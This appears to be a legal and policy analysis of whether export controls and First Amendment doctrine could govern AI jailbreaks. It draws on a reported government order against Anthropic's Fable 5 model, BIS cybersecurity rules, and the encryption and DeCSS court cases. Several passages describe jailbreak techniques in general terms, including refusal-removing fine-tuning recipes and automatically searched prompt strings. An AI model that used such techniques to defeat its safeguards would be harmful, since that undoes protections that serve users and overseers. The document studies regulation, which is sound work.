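The order did not restrict the jailbreak itself, so Amazon's researchers could keep using their method on other models. Anthropic gave the report to Moussouris, who described the method on her company's website while Fable 5 was still offline. She also joked about printing the key instruction on a t-shirt and labelling the shirt a munition. After the controls ended, Anthropic launched a programme inviting researchers to submit more jailbreaks and released a draft scale for rating their severity.

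The government hasn't said why it controlled the model and not the method, but there are several likely reasons. Anthropic was a single, easily identified company that could turn the model off within hours. Nobody could be sure how many people had the method or could work it out, since it consisted largely of asking for normal defensive work. Turning off the model also stopped every other jailbreak of Fable 5, including any that officials had not heard of. Finally, the order gave Anthropic a strong reason to repair the safeguards, while an order to the researchers would have left them unrepaired.

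Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks if they apply at the right chokepoints. A closed model's servers are an unusually good chokepoint, but there is none for a jailbreak prompt that is just a sentence of English. If someone had used a similar method on an open-weight model, the government could not have ordered anyone to switch the model off, and might have been more tempted to restrict the method itself.

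Controlling the model was a very disruptive response to this jailbreak. American customers lost access to a product they were legally entitled to use, and security teams went without a defensive tool for nearly three weeks.

### Whether BIS could send such a letter to a person with a jailbreak

Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to inform "a person", which can be an individual or a company. If a security consultant in Virginia were negotiating to sell an unpublished jailbreak for a leading model to a broker with links to Russian military intelligence, BIS could write to the consultant and require a licence for that sale. The control list would not need an entry for jailbreaks, because the provision applies to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items.

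In some respects this letter would be easier to defend than the one to Anthropic. If the consultant emails the jailbreak to Russia, the email is clearly a release, because the buyer receives the entire jailbreak. The buyer's links also match the purpose of the provision, which concerns military intelligence in listed countries. But BIS would have more trouble showing that a prompt is technology or software. It would have a stronger case with a fine-tuning package, because the package includes a program.

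The letter would no longer cover the jailbreak if the consultant then posted it on a public website, because published information is not subject to the EAR and § 744.22(b) applies only to items that are. BIS could threaten to prosecute the consultant for posting it, but that would contradict its own definition of "published". BIS would also be forbidding, without a hearing, a named person from publishing a text, which is close to a classic prior restraint. EFF, a digital rights group that fought encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restrictions on access to AI models already raise the constitutional problems of those older controls. An order against publishing a prompt would raise them more directly, because the government would be restricting the words themselves.

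Economic sanctions are unlikely to get around this. The statute behind many of them gives the Treasury broad powers over dealings with foreigners, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But it also bars controls on informational materials, which is the protection Legion invoked. A written jailbreak seems to fit that category more naturally than a hosted model does.

A letter binds only the person who receives it, so BIS would have to know who has the jailbreak. It would most often learn this from people who report what they find, as Amazon's researchers did, and these are the people it has least reason to restrain. Someone who planned to sell a jailbreak to a foreign agency would not announce it. If researchers came to expect a letter after each report, some would stop reporting or would publish first.

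The private letter also makes it hard to tell whether the order was a security measure or a reprisal. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export limits on models may be justified, questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns. Anthropic could publicise its letter, meet officials daily and rely on dozens of prominent experts to defend it. A graduate student who had embarrassed a politically connected company by jailbreaking its model would have far fewer ways to respond.

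A letter would be most useful in Case C, if BIS learned of the fine-tuning package before the sender emailed it and had reason to think the recipient worked for a listed country's military intelligence. It could also work against the company in Case D, which has an address and a customer list. BIS could require licences for sales to particular suspicious buyers abroad, as it has done with chips. If it required a licence for every foreign customer, a small company might do what Anthropic did and stop selling to everyone. In Case A, the letter would arrive after the post had gone up. In Case B, the researcher's work is outside the EAR even before publication, so there would be no item for the letter to cover.

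## Export controls on hacking tools and their effect on security research

A letter like Lutnick's applies only to its recipient, so BIS would need to add an entry to its control list to control jailbreaks in general. The closest existing entries cover hacking tools. Governments agreed on these internationally in 2013, but the United States did not finish its own version until 2022, largely because the first draft would have required licences for much ordinary security work.

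### The Wassenaar Arrangement and "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. It had 41 members in 2015, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register. The members have revised the lists every year since 1996, and changes need consensus. Each state applies the lists through its own law, so a new entry does not bind an American exporter until BIS adds it to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

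In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries based on a new term, "intrusion software". Such software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer. It must also extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. Spyware usually fits this definition, as do many exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw.

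The entries control the equipment and software that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In BIS's numbering, 4D004 covers the software tools, 4E001.a covers technology for making or using those tools, and 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. If a company sells a police force a system for infecting phones and collecting their data, 4D004 covers the system but not the program installed on each phone.

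The members presumably left intrusion software itself off the list because it spreads to its victims' computers. If they had listed it, anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might have been exporting a controlled item, and so might an antivirus firm that sent a sample to a colleague abroad.

### The American proposal of 2015

In May 2015, BIS proposed much stricter rules for implementing the entries than those it eventually adopted. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost none of the usual exceptions would have applied. BIS would have refused licences by default for any product with "rootkit" or "zero-day" capability. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS could also have asked applicants for their source code.

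Under the proposal, technology for developing intrusion software included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". An American who privately explained to a German software company how to exploit a flaw in its product might therefore have needed a licence. Giving the same explanation to a foreign colleague in the next office would have been a deemed export. Rapid7, which makes the testing tool Metasploit, warned in its *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) that the regulated acts included using technical experience abroad if it had been acquired in the United States.

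BIS admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments, which it later summarised in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the intended targets inaccurately. Others objected to the number of licences companies would need for work that improves security, or warned that the control on know-how could cripple research.

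Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update* reports that commenters thought the rule could cover general programming environments and self-updating antivirus programs. They also argued that the victim of an attack might need a licence before showing an infected device to a foreign forensic specialist. Leaving intrusion software off the list should have avoided this sort of problem.

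BIS tried to calm critics by publishing 32 answers to common questions. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied that the answers did not fix the rule's excessive breadth or its ambiguity. BIS then dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to change the international text. Katie Moussouris, who later read the Amazon report on Fable 5, was a technical expert on the American delegation.

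### The exemptions and the final rule

The members agreed on three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They also excluded products that only deliver basic software updates and exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

The American rule in the Federal Register defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. It defines cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information about an incident with the same kinds of people or organisations so that they can address it. Both definitions therefore depend on who receives the information and why.

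BIS issued an interim rule in October 2021 and a final one in May 2022. It added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets people export the listed tools and know-how to most of the world without applying for a licence. As the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out, the exception is not available for:

- embargoed countries
- most government recipients from a wider group of countries that includes China and Israel
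- private recipients located in some of those countries, including China, unless they are American subsidiaries, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response
- any recipient, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against an information system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator

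The last condition is probably the best part of the rule because it separates penetration testing from the spyware business, which uses similar tools. Penetration testers break into a client's network at the client's request, but spyware customers normally want to get into a phone without its owner's permission. A spyware seller would therefore seldom qualify for the exception, even when selling to a friendly government.

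The exception is still complicated. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes it as so dependent on the facts of each export that it is useful only for a narrow range of transactions. In the Federal Register (2022), BIS responded to a company that feared the rule would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug hunters, because exporters would first have to check them for government ties. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to make these checks, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through individuals acting for them.

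### Evidence of the controls' effects

The 2015 objections were predictions, often made by people whose businesses the rule would have affected, and the US proposal never took effect. But the objections were specific enough to persuade the US government to seek changes to an agreement it had already accepted, and every Wassenaar member then had to agree to those changes.

There is less evidence about the rule that did take effect. BIS received only 12 comments on the 2021 version, which suggests that the changes had answered most of the earlier objections. But the small number of comments is weak evidence about harm, because a researcher who quietly stops working with someone abroad may not write to BIS.

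BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 more licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520, based on about half an hour for each form at $30 an hour. It had no trade data for the new entries on intrusion software, so it assumed that 0.03 percent of shipments under them would need a licence, which came to 50 applications. The other 120 came from data on older entries. The estimate leaves out legal advice, time spent waiting and work that people abandon. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, but nobody offered BIS a better number.

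The effect on spyware sellers is even less clear. BIS does not say in its rulemaking documents how many sales the controls would prevent, or whether refused customers would buy elsewhere. A licence requirement gives officials a chance to stop a sale to an abusive government, and the 2015 proposal would have made human rights part of their review. But BIS has little power over a foreign company that uses no American technology. It is still not known whether the 2013 entries have made spyware harder to buy, so nobody can weigh the inconvenience to defenders against a known benefit.

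### Whether the entries cover jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks do not seem to meet the definition of intrusion software. They defeat a safeguard, but the protective countermeasures in the definition are techniques for running code safely, which do not include a trained refusal. A classifier that screens a model's answers could perhaps count as a monitoring tool, but most jailbreaks leave the computer's programs running normally and extract no data from it. Even a jailbreak that met the definition would not be a controlled item, because the entries do not list intrusion software itself.

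A prompt that makes a model write exploits could still be technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c. The 2015 draft limited this entry to "required" technology. The final text omits that word, so BIS might need to show only that the prompt contains information necessary for development, which is the general test for technology.

A bare request for an exploit doesn't explain how to build one, and neither does a universal jailbreak that works equally well for hacking and for drug recipes. But a prompt that explains how to turn a particular kind of memory error into a working attack and avoid the usual defences could also teach a human programmer. If nobody has published that explanation, 4E001.c may well cover it, even if the model would have answered without a jailbreak. Coverage depends on how much the prompt explains about hacking, so the entry covers some elicitation prompts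 but not most jailbreaks.

Oddly, these entries might cover a chatbot's detailed lesson on writing attack code but would not cover working attack code it produced. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that a finished exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item, even if it is unpublished, although a military one may fall under the ITAR. Unpublished information about how to develop the exploit can be controlled.

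Programs fit these controls better than prompts do. Entry 4D004 controls software specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software. A program that repeatedly calls a model and tests the resulting code until it has a working exploit could meet that description. So could an open-weight model retrained specifically to write exploits. The training script might then fall under 4D001.a, which covers software used to develop 4D004 software, and unpublished instructions for the retraining might fall under 4E001.a. A recipe that simply removes refusals is harder to include because it isn't specially designed for hacking.

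BIS has answered a question about jailbreaking phones, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions on what the owner can install. A person in the United States who downloads a jailbreaking tool and uses it on a phone is not exporting anything. A commercially sold tool specially designed to deliver the necessary exploits could fall under 4D004, but a publicly available one would be outside the EAR. The post in Case A would also be outside the EAR because it is publicly available.

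The entries probably do not cover the attack code in Case B if it only produces prompts that defeat a model's refusals. They also do not cover the fine-tuning package in Case C unless its maker designed it to produce a hacking model.

In Case D, the prompts help a model find software flaws. BIS says that a scanner which finds flaws without exploiting them is not controlled, and the same reasoning should apply to these prompts. If the company added detailed, unpublished instructions for exploiting the flaws, it might need to rely on the licence exception. The exception would let it sell to a bank in Shanghai without applying for a licence, but not to a gang if it had reason to think the gang would attack other people's systems.

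The company might still face export controls even if it built its product from public material. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* notes that published information can lose its exclusion from the controls when a company incorporates it into a proprietary product. Keeping the tools in the United States would be safer. BIS says that running penetration testing software from an American server is not an export, so the company could run its prompts there and send customers only the results, provided the results contained no controlled know-how.

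### An exemption for AI red-teamers

If BIS listed jailbreaks or recipes, it would need an exemption for red-teamers, the people who attack models to find weaknesses. The existing definition of vulnerability disclosure would cover the simplest case, a report to a developer that can fix the problem. BIS's examples of eligible recipients also include standards organisations and organisers of bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. An exemption for AI would have to cover reports to other developers whose models share the weakness, companies that run someone else's model, and government testers such as the AI Security Institute.

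The definition is harder to apply to open-weight models because it requires that people share the information to resolve the vulnerability, and nobody can repair every downloaded copy. An exemption would need to cover other forms of remediation, such as adding filters to hosted versions or training the next version to resist the attack.

It would also need to cover work that isn't aimed at fixing a single flaw, such as collecting attacks to train safeguards. BIS has said that routine sharing for general research does not count as vulnerability disclosure when it is unrelated to a specific vulnerability or incident. Commenters on the 2021 rule asked BIS to cover such sharing, but BIS declined in the final rule, arguing that much of the information they were worried about was not controlled anyway.

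If a rule on jailbreaks copied the current exemption for vulnerability disclosure, the exemption would not cover two academics exchanging a private set of jailbreaks if neither was responsible for fixing a model. The fundamental research exclusion might still apply, but not to any prompts they meant to withhold from publication.

The disclosure exemption for know-how applies to any kind of recipient, but the licence exception for tools generally excludes governments in the listed countries, even when the purpose is disclosure. An American could therefore explain an attack to a Chinese state laboratory responsible for fixing the affected system, and even send the exploit, but would need a licence to send a tool specially designed to deliver exploits. The licence requirement might be a reasonable precaution, since the laboratory could often test its repair with the exploit alone.

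Training courses would need their own rule. BIS exempts university courses open to the public, and private training can also be exempt when its purpose is to find and fix vulnerabilities. Teaching a foreign organisation to exploit a flaw for offensive operations is not exempt. The same lesson could therefore be exempt or controlled, depending on what the students planned to do.

### A template or a warning

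The history of these controls gives some support for using the entries as a template. After the revisions, BIS could control hacking platforms without controlling exploits, public information or most vulnerability disclosure. Under the rule, the system owner's consent also distinguishes an authorised test from an attack. A rule for AI could include these protections from the start and avoid the mistakes of 2015.

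Moussouris draws the opposite lesson in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, arguing that "over-controlling dual-use technology only weakens your own side". She says the original wording would have required licences for urgent exchanges between defenders, and that the harm from such drafting can take years to undo. She has an interest in the question because she runs a company that helps organisations manage vulnerabilities, but the record supports her on this point, as more than eight years passed between the 2013 agreement and the final American rule. Defenders were more visible to regulators than attackers were, and had more reason to comply.

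The evidence does not fully support her broader claim that such controls do nothing to slow attackers. Attackers can use foreign tools, but that does not show that every refused sale fails to slow them.

The fixes to the controls also relied on features of computer security that AI only partly shares. Security researchers had established ways to report flaws to people who could fix them, and officials could usually distinguish a platform that delivers attacks from the attack itself. A jailbreak prompt needs no such platform. If BIS followed the 2022 rule closely, it could control programs that generate jailbreaks automatically and unpublished know-how for developing jailbreaks. It would not control finished jailbreak prompts, because the present rule does not control finished exploits.

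## The encryption cases of the 1990s

If the US government required a licence to post a jailbreak prompt or a fine-tuning recipe, someone would probably challenge the rule under the First Amendment. The closest precedents are three lawsuits from the 1990s, brought by people who needed a licence to share encryption software.

### Why the government treated encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of its history, governments and armies kept the subject largely to themselves. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages. A State Department official told one of the courts that the spread of encryption products would make this harder, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use the products too. The State Department therefore put encryption on the Munitions List.

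By the 1990s, businesses and private citizens also needed encryption to protect data on the internet. In a November 1996 memorandum (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), President Clinton cited these civilian uses and the economic value of the market, and moved export control of most encryption products to the Commerce Department. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept on the Munitions List only encryption products designed or adapted for military use. It also said that the transfer did not free any product from export controls.

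The new Commerce rules were strict. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), required a licence to export encryption items to any country except Canada, unless an exception applied. The Bureau offered easier terms to companies that promised to develop products that let officials with legal authority recover messages. Posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads. The Bureau also reserved the option to extend the controls to printed code that a scanner could read.

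Exporters often objected that foreigners could already get similar products elsewhere. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) let the Commerce Department disregard this objection and said that courts could not examine whether such products were available abroad without exposing classified information.

### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for several encryption algorithms. The Department replied within three weeks that the book was not covered. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The Department classified the disk as a defence article and rejected his two appeals. Karn sued in September 1995.

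In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government. He held that the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing the decision to classify the disk as a defence article. He could still hear Karn's constitutional claims, and he assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code and its comments for human readers.

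Richey held that the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for a rule, whatever form the speech takes. The government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and had no objection to the ideas in the code. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, using the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, in which the Supreme Court had upheld a ban on burning draft cards.

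Karn argued that the control achieved little, because people abroad could get the same algorithms from the internet or the book. Richey declined to consider this, since he thought it was for the President to judge the harm from spreading encryption, as a matter of foreign policy. He therefore accepted the government's word on the point Karn most wanted to dispute, although intermediate scrutiny is supposed to test whether a rule serves its purpose. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because a reader would have to type or scan the printed code before using it.

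Karn appealed, but the encryption rules moved to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the district court to consider the new rules and expressly declined to decide the constitutional questions.

### Bernstein and the missing safeguards

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around any of several public hash functions. He described Snuffle in an academic paper, in source code that fitted on four printed pages, and in English instructions that restated the code almost line by line.

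The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued in February 1995, it dropped that requirement for the paper but not for the code or the instructions. District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that the ITAR's encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new Commerce rules.

In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing scheme without having applied for a licence. He could if the scheme gave officials too much discretion and was closely enough connected to expression. The excessive discretion was easier to show, because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed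 inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, with no more specific guidance in the rules.

The connection to expression depended on what source code is. Fletcher relied on cryptographers' statements that they use code to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that source code is written for people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program converts it into object code. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government unlimited power to license speech.

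Fletcher then measured the scheme against the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship:

- **A short, fixed time limit.** Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but after a referral there was no limit. They had to decide internal appeals only "within a reasonable time".
- **Prompt review by a court.** The regulations did not allow any judicial review of the final decision.
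- **A burden on the government to go to court and prove its case.** Judges disagree about whether every licensing scheme needs this, and Fletcher left the question open because the rules had already failed on the other two.

The panel concluded that the rules were a prior restraint because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked these protections. Even a content-neutral scheme can't make speech depend on an official's unlimited discretion, so it did not matter that the government was not trying to suppress any particular idea.

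Fletcher stressed that her decision was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she left open the status of object code and the choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so the panel did not have to apply the exception for such emergencies.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein sometimes use source code to communicate, but considered it mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He reasoned that turning code into a working program takes a few keystrokes, and that most people who obtain encryption software want to protect their messages, not discuss how it works. Because the rules covered hardware and software but not printed articles, Nelson thought they regulated conduct that was only occasionally expressive. In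 his view, Bernstein therefore could not challenge the rules as a whole, but might still have shown that they were unconstitutional as applied to his own work.

Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's majority opinion but recognised the force of Nelson's dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

### Junger's website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to the course. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that the export rules covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained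 the controlled software.

The district court ruled against Junger because it thought the function of source code outweighed its expressive value. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

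The Sixth Circuit thought the code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. Martin discussed intermediate scrutiny and quoted a Supreme Court requirement that the government show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially. National security could outweigh Junger's interest in sharing the code, but the evidence so far did not show whether it did.

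The Commerce Department changed its rules while the appeal in *Junger* was pending. When the appeals court sent the case back, the district court therefore first had to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules as a whole. Accounts often describe the case as sent back for intermediate scrutiny, which is roughly right but leaves out this first step.

### The 2000 rules and the end of the lawsuits

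The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) removed most of what Bernstein and Junger had objected to. Anyone could now post publicly available source code without a licence or prior review, if they did not charge royalties on products made from it and either told the Bureau where the code was or sent it a copy. The Bureau estimated that a notice would take five minutes. Posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. Today's exception for published encryption software descends from these rules.

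The government had announced this policy four months after the panel's ruling in *Bernstein*. It cited electronic commerce and privacy as well as security, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

The Ninth Circuit had already agreed to rehear *Bernstein* before a larger group of judges, and Chief Judge Hug's order withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). EFF expected the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. But the rehearing never took place because the rules changed first. The Ninth Circuit returned the case to Patel in April 2000 (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016).

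Bernstein continued the case because he considered the new rules too burdensome as well. At a hearing in 2002, the government's lawyer said officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She said Bernstein could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement", according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003).

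### What the decisions are worth today

The courts never settled for the whole country whether code is speech, though people often say these cases established that it is. The Supreme Court did not hear any of the three. The press headline *Encryption code is speech, judge rules* accurately described one of Patel's rulings.

*Junger* has the most authority. Federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee must follow its holding that the First Amendment protects source code, and judges elsewhere may find it persuasive. But the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the encryption rules were constitutional or whether a licensing scheme for code is a prior restraint.

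The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel opinion in *Bernstein*, so it is not binding anywhere, even in that circuit. A lawyer can still use its arguments. Its analysis of licensing is stronger than its withdrawn status suggests, because it relies on Supreme Court decisions, including *Freedman*, that remain good law. Patel's own rulings bind no other court and concern rules that no longer exist.

Richey's decision in *Karn* doesn't bind other judges either, and the appeals court sent the case back without endorsing his view of the First Amendment. The government can still cite the decision as an example of a judge accepting a security rationale for controlling code without examining the evidence.

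### A prompt as speech and as a command

Of the texts in these cases, Bernstein's English instructions look most like a jailbreak prompt. Fletcher thought they were "if anything, nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than Bernstein's source code. Anyone who reads English can read most jailbreaks, and a security researcher can learn from one why a safeguard failed, so Nelson's point that few people understand a line of code barely applies to jailbreaks.

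But Bernstein addressed his instructions to programmers, who would still have to write the program. A jailbreak is usually addressed to a model, which responds as soon as the user sends the prompt. A lawyer defending a jailbreak therefore could not argue, as Fletcher did about source code, that it doesn't control a computer directly. In this respect a prompt is more functional than Bernstein's code, even though it looks more like ordinary speech.

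Her remark about spoken commands fits a jailbreak better. She imagined machines acting on ordinary language, and she thought that language should keep its First Amendment protection. This seems right, because otherwise the government could require licenses for more and more ordinary writing as machines became able to follow it. The government might still be able to restrict a prompt, but it couldn't avoid the First Amendment just because a machine acts on the words.

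Some jailbreaks would be harder to defend. A program can search for strings of characters that make a model comply, and such a string may mean nothing to a human reader. It resembles object code. Fletcher did not decide whether object code was protected, because she had no evidence that cryptographers used it to express ideas. A researcher who publishes the string with an explanation of how it works has a much better claim to protection than someone who sells the string alone.

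The training script in a fine-tuning recipe is source code, so *Junger* applies to it more directly than to a prompt. The researcher in Case B, who posts a paper and the code for an attack, is in nearly the same position as Bernstein. The sender in Case C is more like the software user in Nelson's dissent, since the recipient wants an altered model and may never read the script. Under *Junger*, the script would still have some protection, but its function would weigh in the government's favour. The recipient's nationality would not remove that protection since, as Fletcher noted, the right belongs to the American speaker, whether the audience is at home or abroad.

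The outcome might then depend on how closely a judge examined the government's evidence. A judge who followed Richey could accept that officials were concerned with what a jailbreak makes a model do, and defer to their view of the danger. A judge who followed *Junger* would want evidence that shared jailbreaks cause real harm and that licensing would reduce it. The government might struggle to provide that evidence for something like the Amazon technique, since Anthropic found that other models could identify the same flaws without it.

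### Whether a better licensing scheme would pass

Congress could try to write a licensing scheme that meets Fletcher's objections. It might require a licence only for a prompt or recipe that reliably makes a listed model help with a listed task, such as producing a nerve agent. Officials would have two weeks to decide, and the applicant could publish if they missed the deadline. An applicant who was refused could go to court at once. To be safe, the law could also require the government to start the court case and prove the danger.

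Such a scheme would probably satisfy the procedural part of the *Bernstein* decision. It would differ greatly from the rules of the 1990s and from a private letter ordering someone not to post a prompt. Congress would have to expressly provide for the court review. Richey noted that the dual-use export statute of his time excluded decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review, and the 2018 Act that replaced it has a similar exclusion.

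Procedural safeguards alone would not be enough, though. The film censors in *Freedman* were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, and the safeguards existed to stop them from suppressing protected films too. A jailbreak does not obviously belong to any unprotected category, so the government would still have to justify forbidding the text under whichever level of scrutiny the court chose. Fletcher did not say which level that should be.

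The deadlines would also be difficult to keep. In 1996 the Bureau told exporters to allow 40 days for a licence. In that time a developer might block the jailbreak, and the wait would then have delayed the researcher's paper without any benefit. A two-week limit would reduce this problem but leave officials little time for testing.

Court review is difficult if the evidence is secret. Clinton thought judges could not examine the foreign availability of encryption without revealing classified information, and officials might say the same about evidence of how a model could help a weapons programme. A judge could examine the evidence in private, but the applicant would then have to respond to evidence they could not see.

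A rule modeled on the notice system of 2000 would be easier to defend, because nobody would have to wait for permission. It could let a researcher post a jailbreak on condition that they send a copy to the government and the model's developer at the same time, so the developer could start on a fix immediately. Fletcher's objections to licensing would not apply directly, although a duty to notify could still burden people like Pliny the Liberator who publish under a pseudonym, unless they could send the notice without giving their names. The rule would not keep the jailbreak from anyone else who saw the post.

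## Code as speech in the DVD decryption and printable gun cases

In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on sharing code and upheld the ban. None of the appeals courts in the encryption cases had reached that step. The Second Circuit case is the closest precedent for a law against sharing jailbreaks because the program at issue defeated a safeguard.

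### A program that unlocked DVDs

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could play them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player. He then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a DVD and lets the user copy the film. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player.

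Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, wrote an article about DeCSS for its website. He included the program's source code and object code and linked to other sites that carried it. He said his readers wanted to see the evidence. Eight studios sued him in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

The relevant part of the Act, 17 U.S.C. § 1201(a)(2), forbids people to offer, provide or otherwise "traffic in" technology for getting past a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The technology must meet at least one of three conditions:

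- its main purpose, as designed or produced, is to get past such a measure
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that
- the person providing it, or someone working with them, markets it for that use and knows this

The studios therefore did not have to prove that Corley, or anyone using the program he posted, had copied a film. The Act probably doesn't cover most jailbreaks, because a chatbot's safeguards control what it will answer, not who can access a copyrighted work.

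In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), Corley argued that the government can't ban a program just because someone might use it, just as it can't ban a recipe or a blueprint because someone might follow it. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech when it conveys information to people, and that even object code can do this because some programmers read it. But the court distinguished programs from recipes because a program can produce its result at a single click, while someone has to understand a recipe and act on it. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key that is also a form of communication.

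The court thought the ban applied to DeCSS only because of what the program made a computer do, so it considered the ban content-neutral and used intermediate scrutiny. The government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films, and Corley had not shown that any lesser restriction would stop the program from spreading instantly around the world. Congress could have punished only the people who gained access illegally, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method.

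The court accepted fairly thin evidence of harm. The proof that DeCSS had increased piracy was indirect, and hundreds of websites had already posted the program. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, thought the only rational assumption was that people would use such a program once it spread, and the appeals court quoted him at length. A government defending a ban on jailbreaks would much prefer this approach to that of the *Junger* court, which wanted evidence of real harm.

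DeCSS gave the user a copy of the film, but a jailbreak may fail, and even when a universal one works, the user still has to ask for something harmful and then act on the answer. A judge could reasonably find a weaker connection between sharing and harm for jailbreaks than for DeCSS, except perhaps when the model's answer is an exploit that the user can run immediately.

The procedure also differed from export licensing. Corley published without asking permission, and Kaplan ordered him to stop, first temporarily after a hearing and then permanently after a trial. *Corley* is therefore a better precedent for a law that bans sharing certain jailbreaks than for one that requires a licence first, and it does not answer the objections to licensing in *Bernstein*.

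The Second Circuit's reasoning about content may also be weaker today. It treated the government's purpose as decisive, but in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a law that on its face singles out speech by its content gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is innocent. Officials would have to argue that a rule about text that unlocks a model targets the text's function rather than its content.

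### Links to the program

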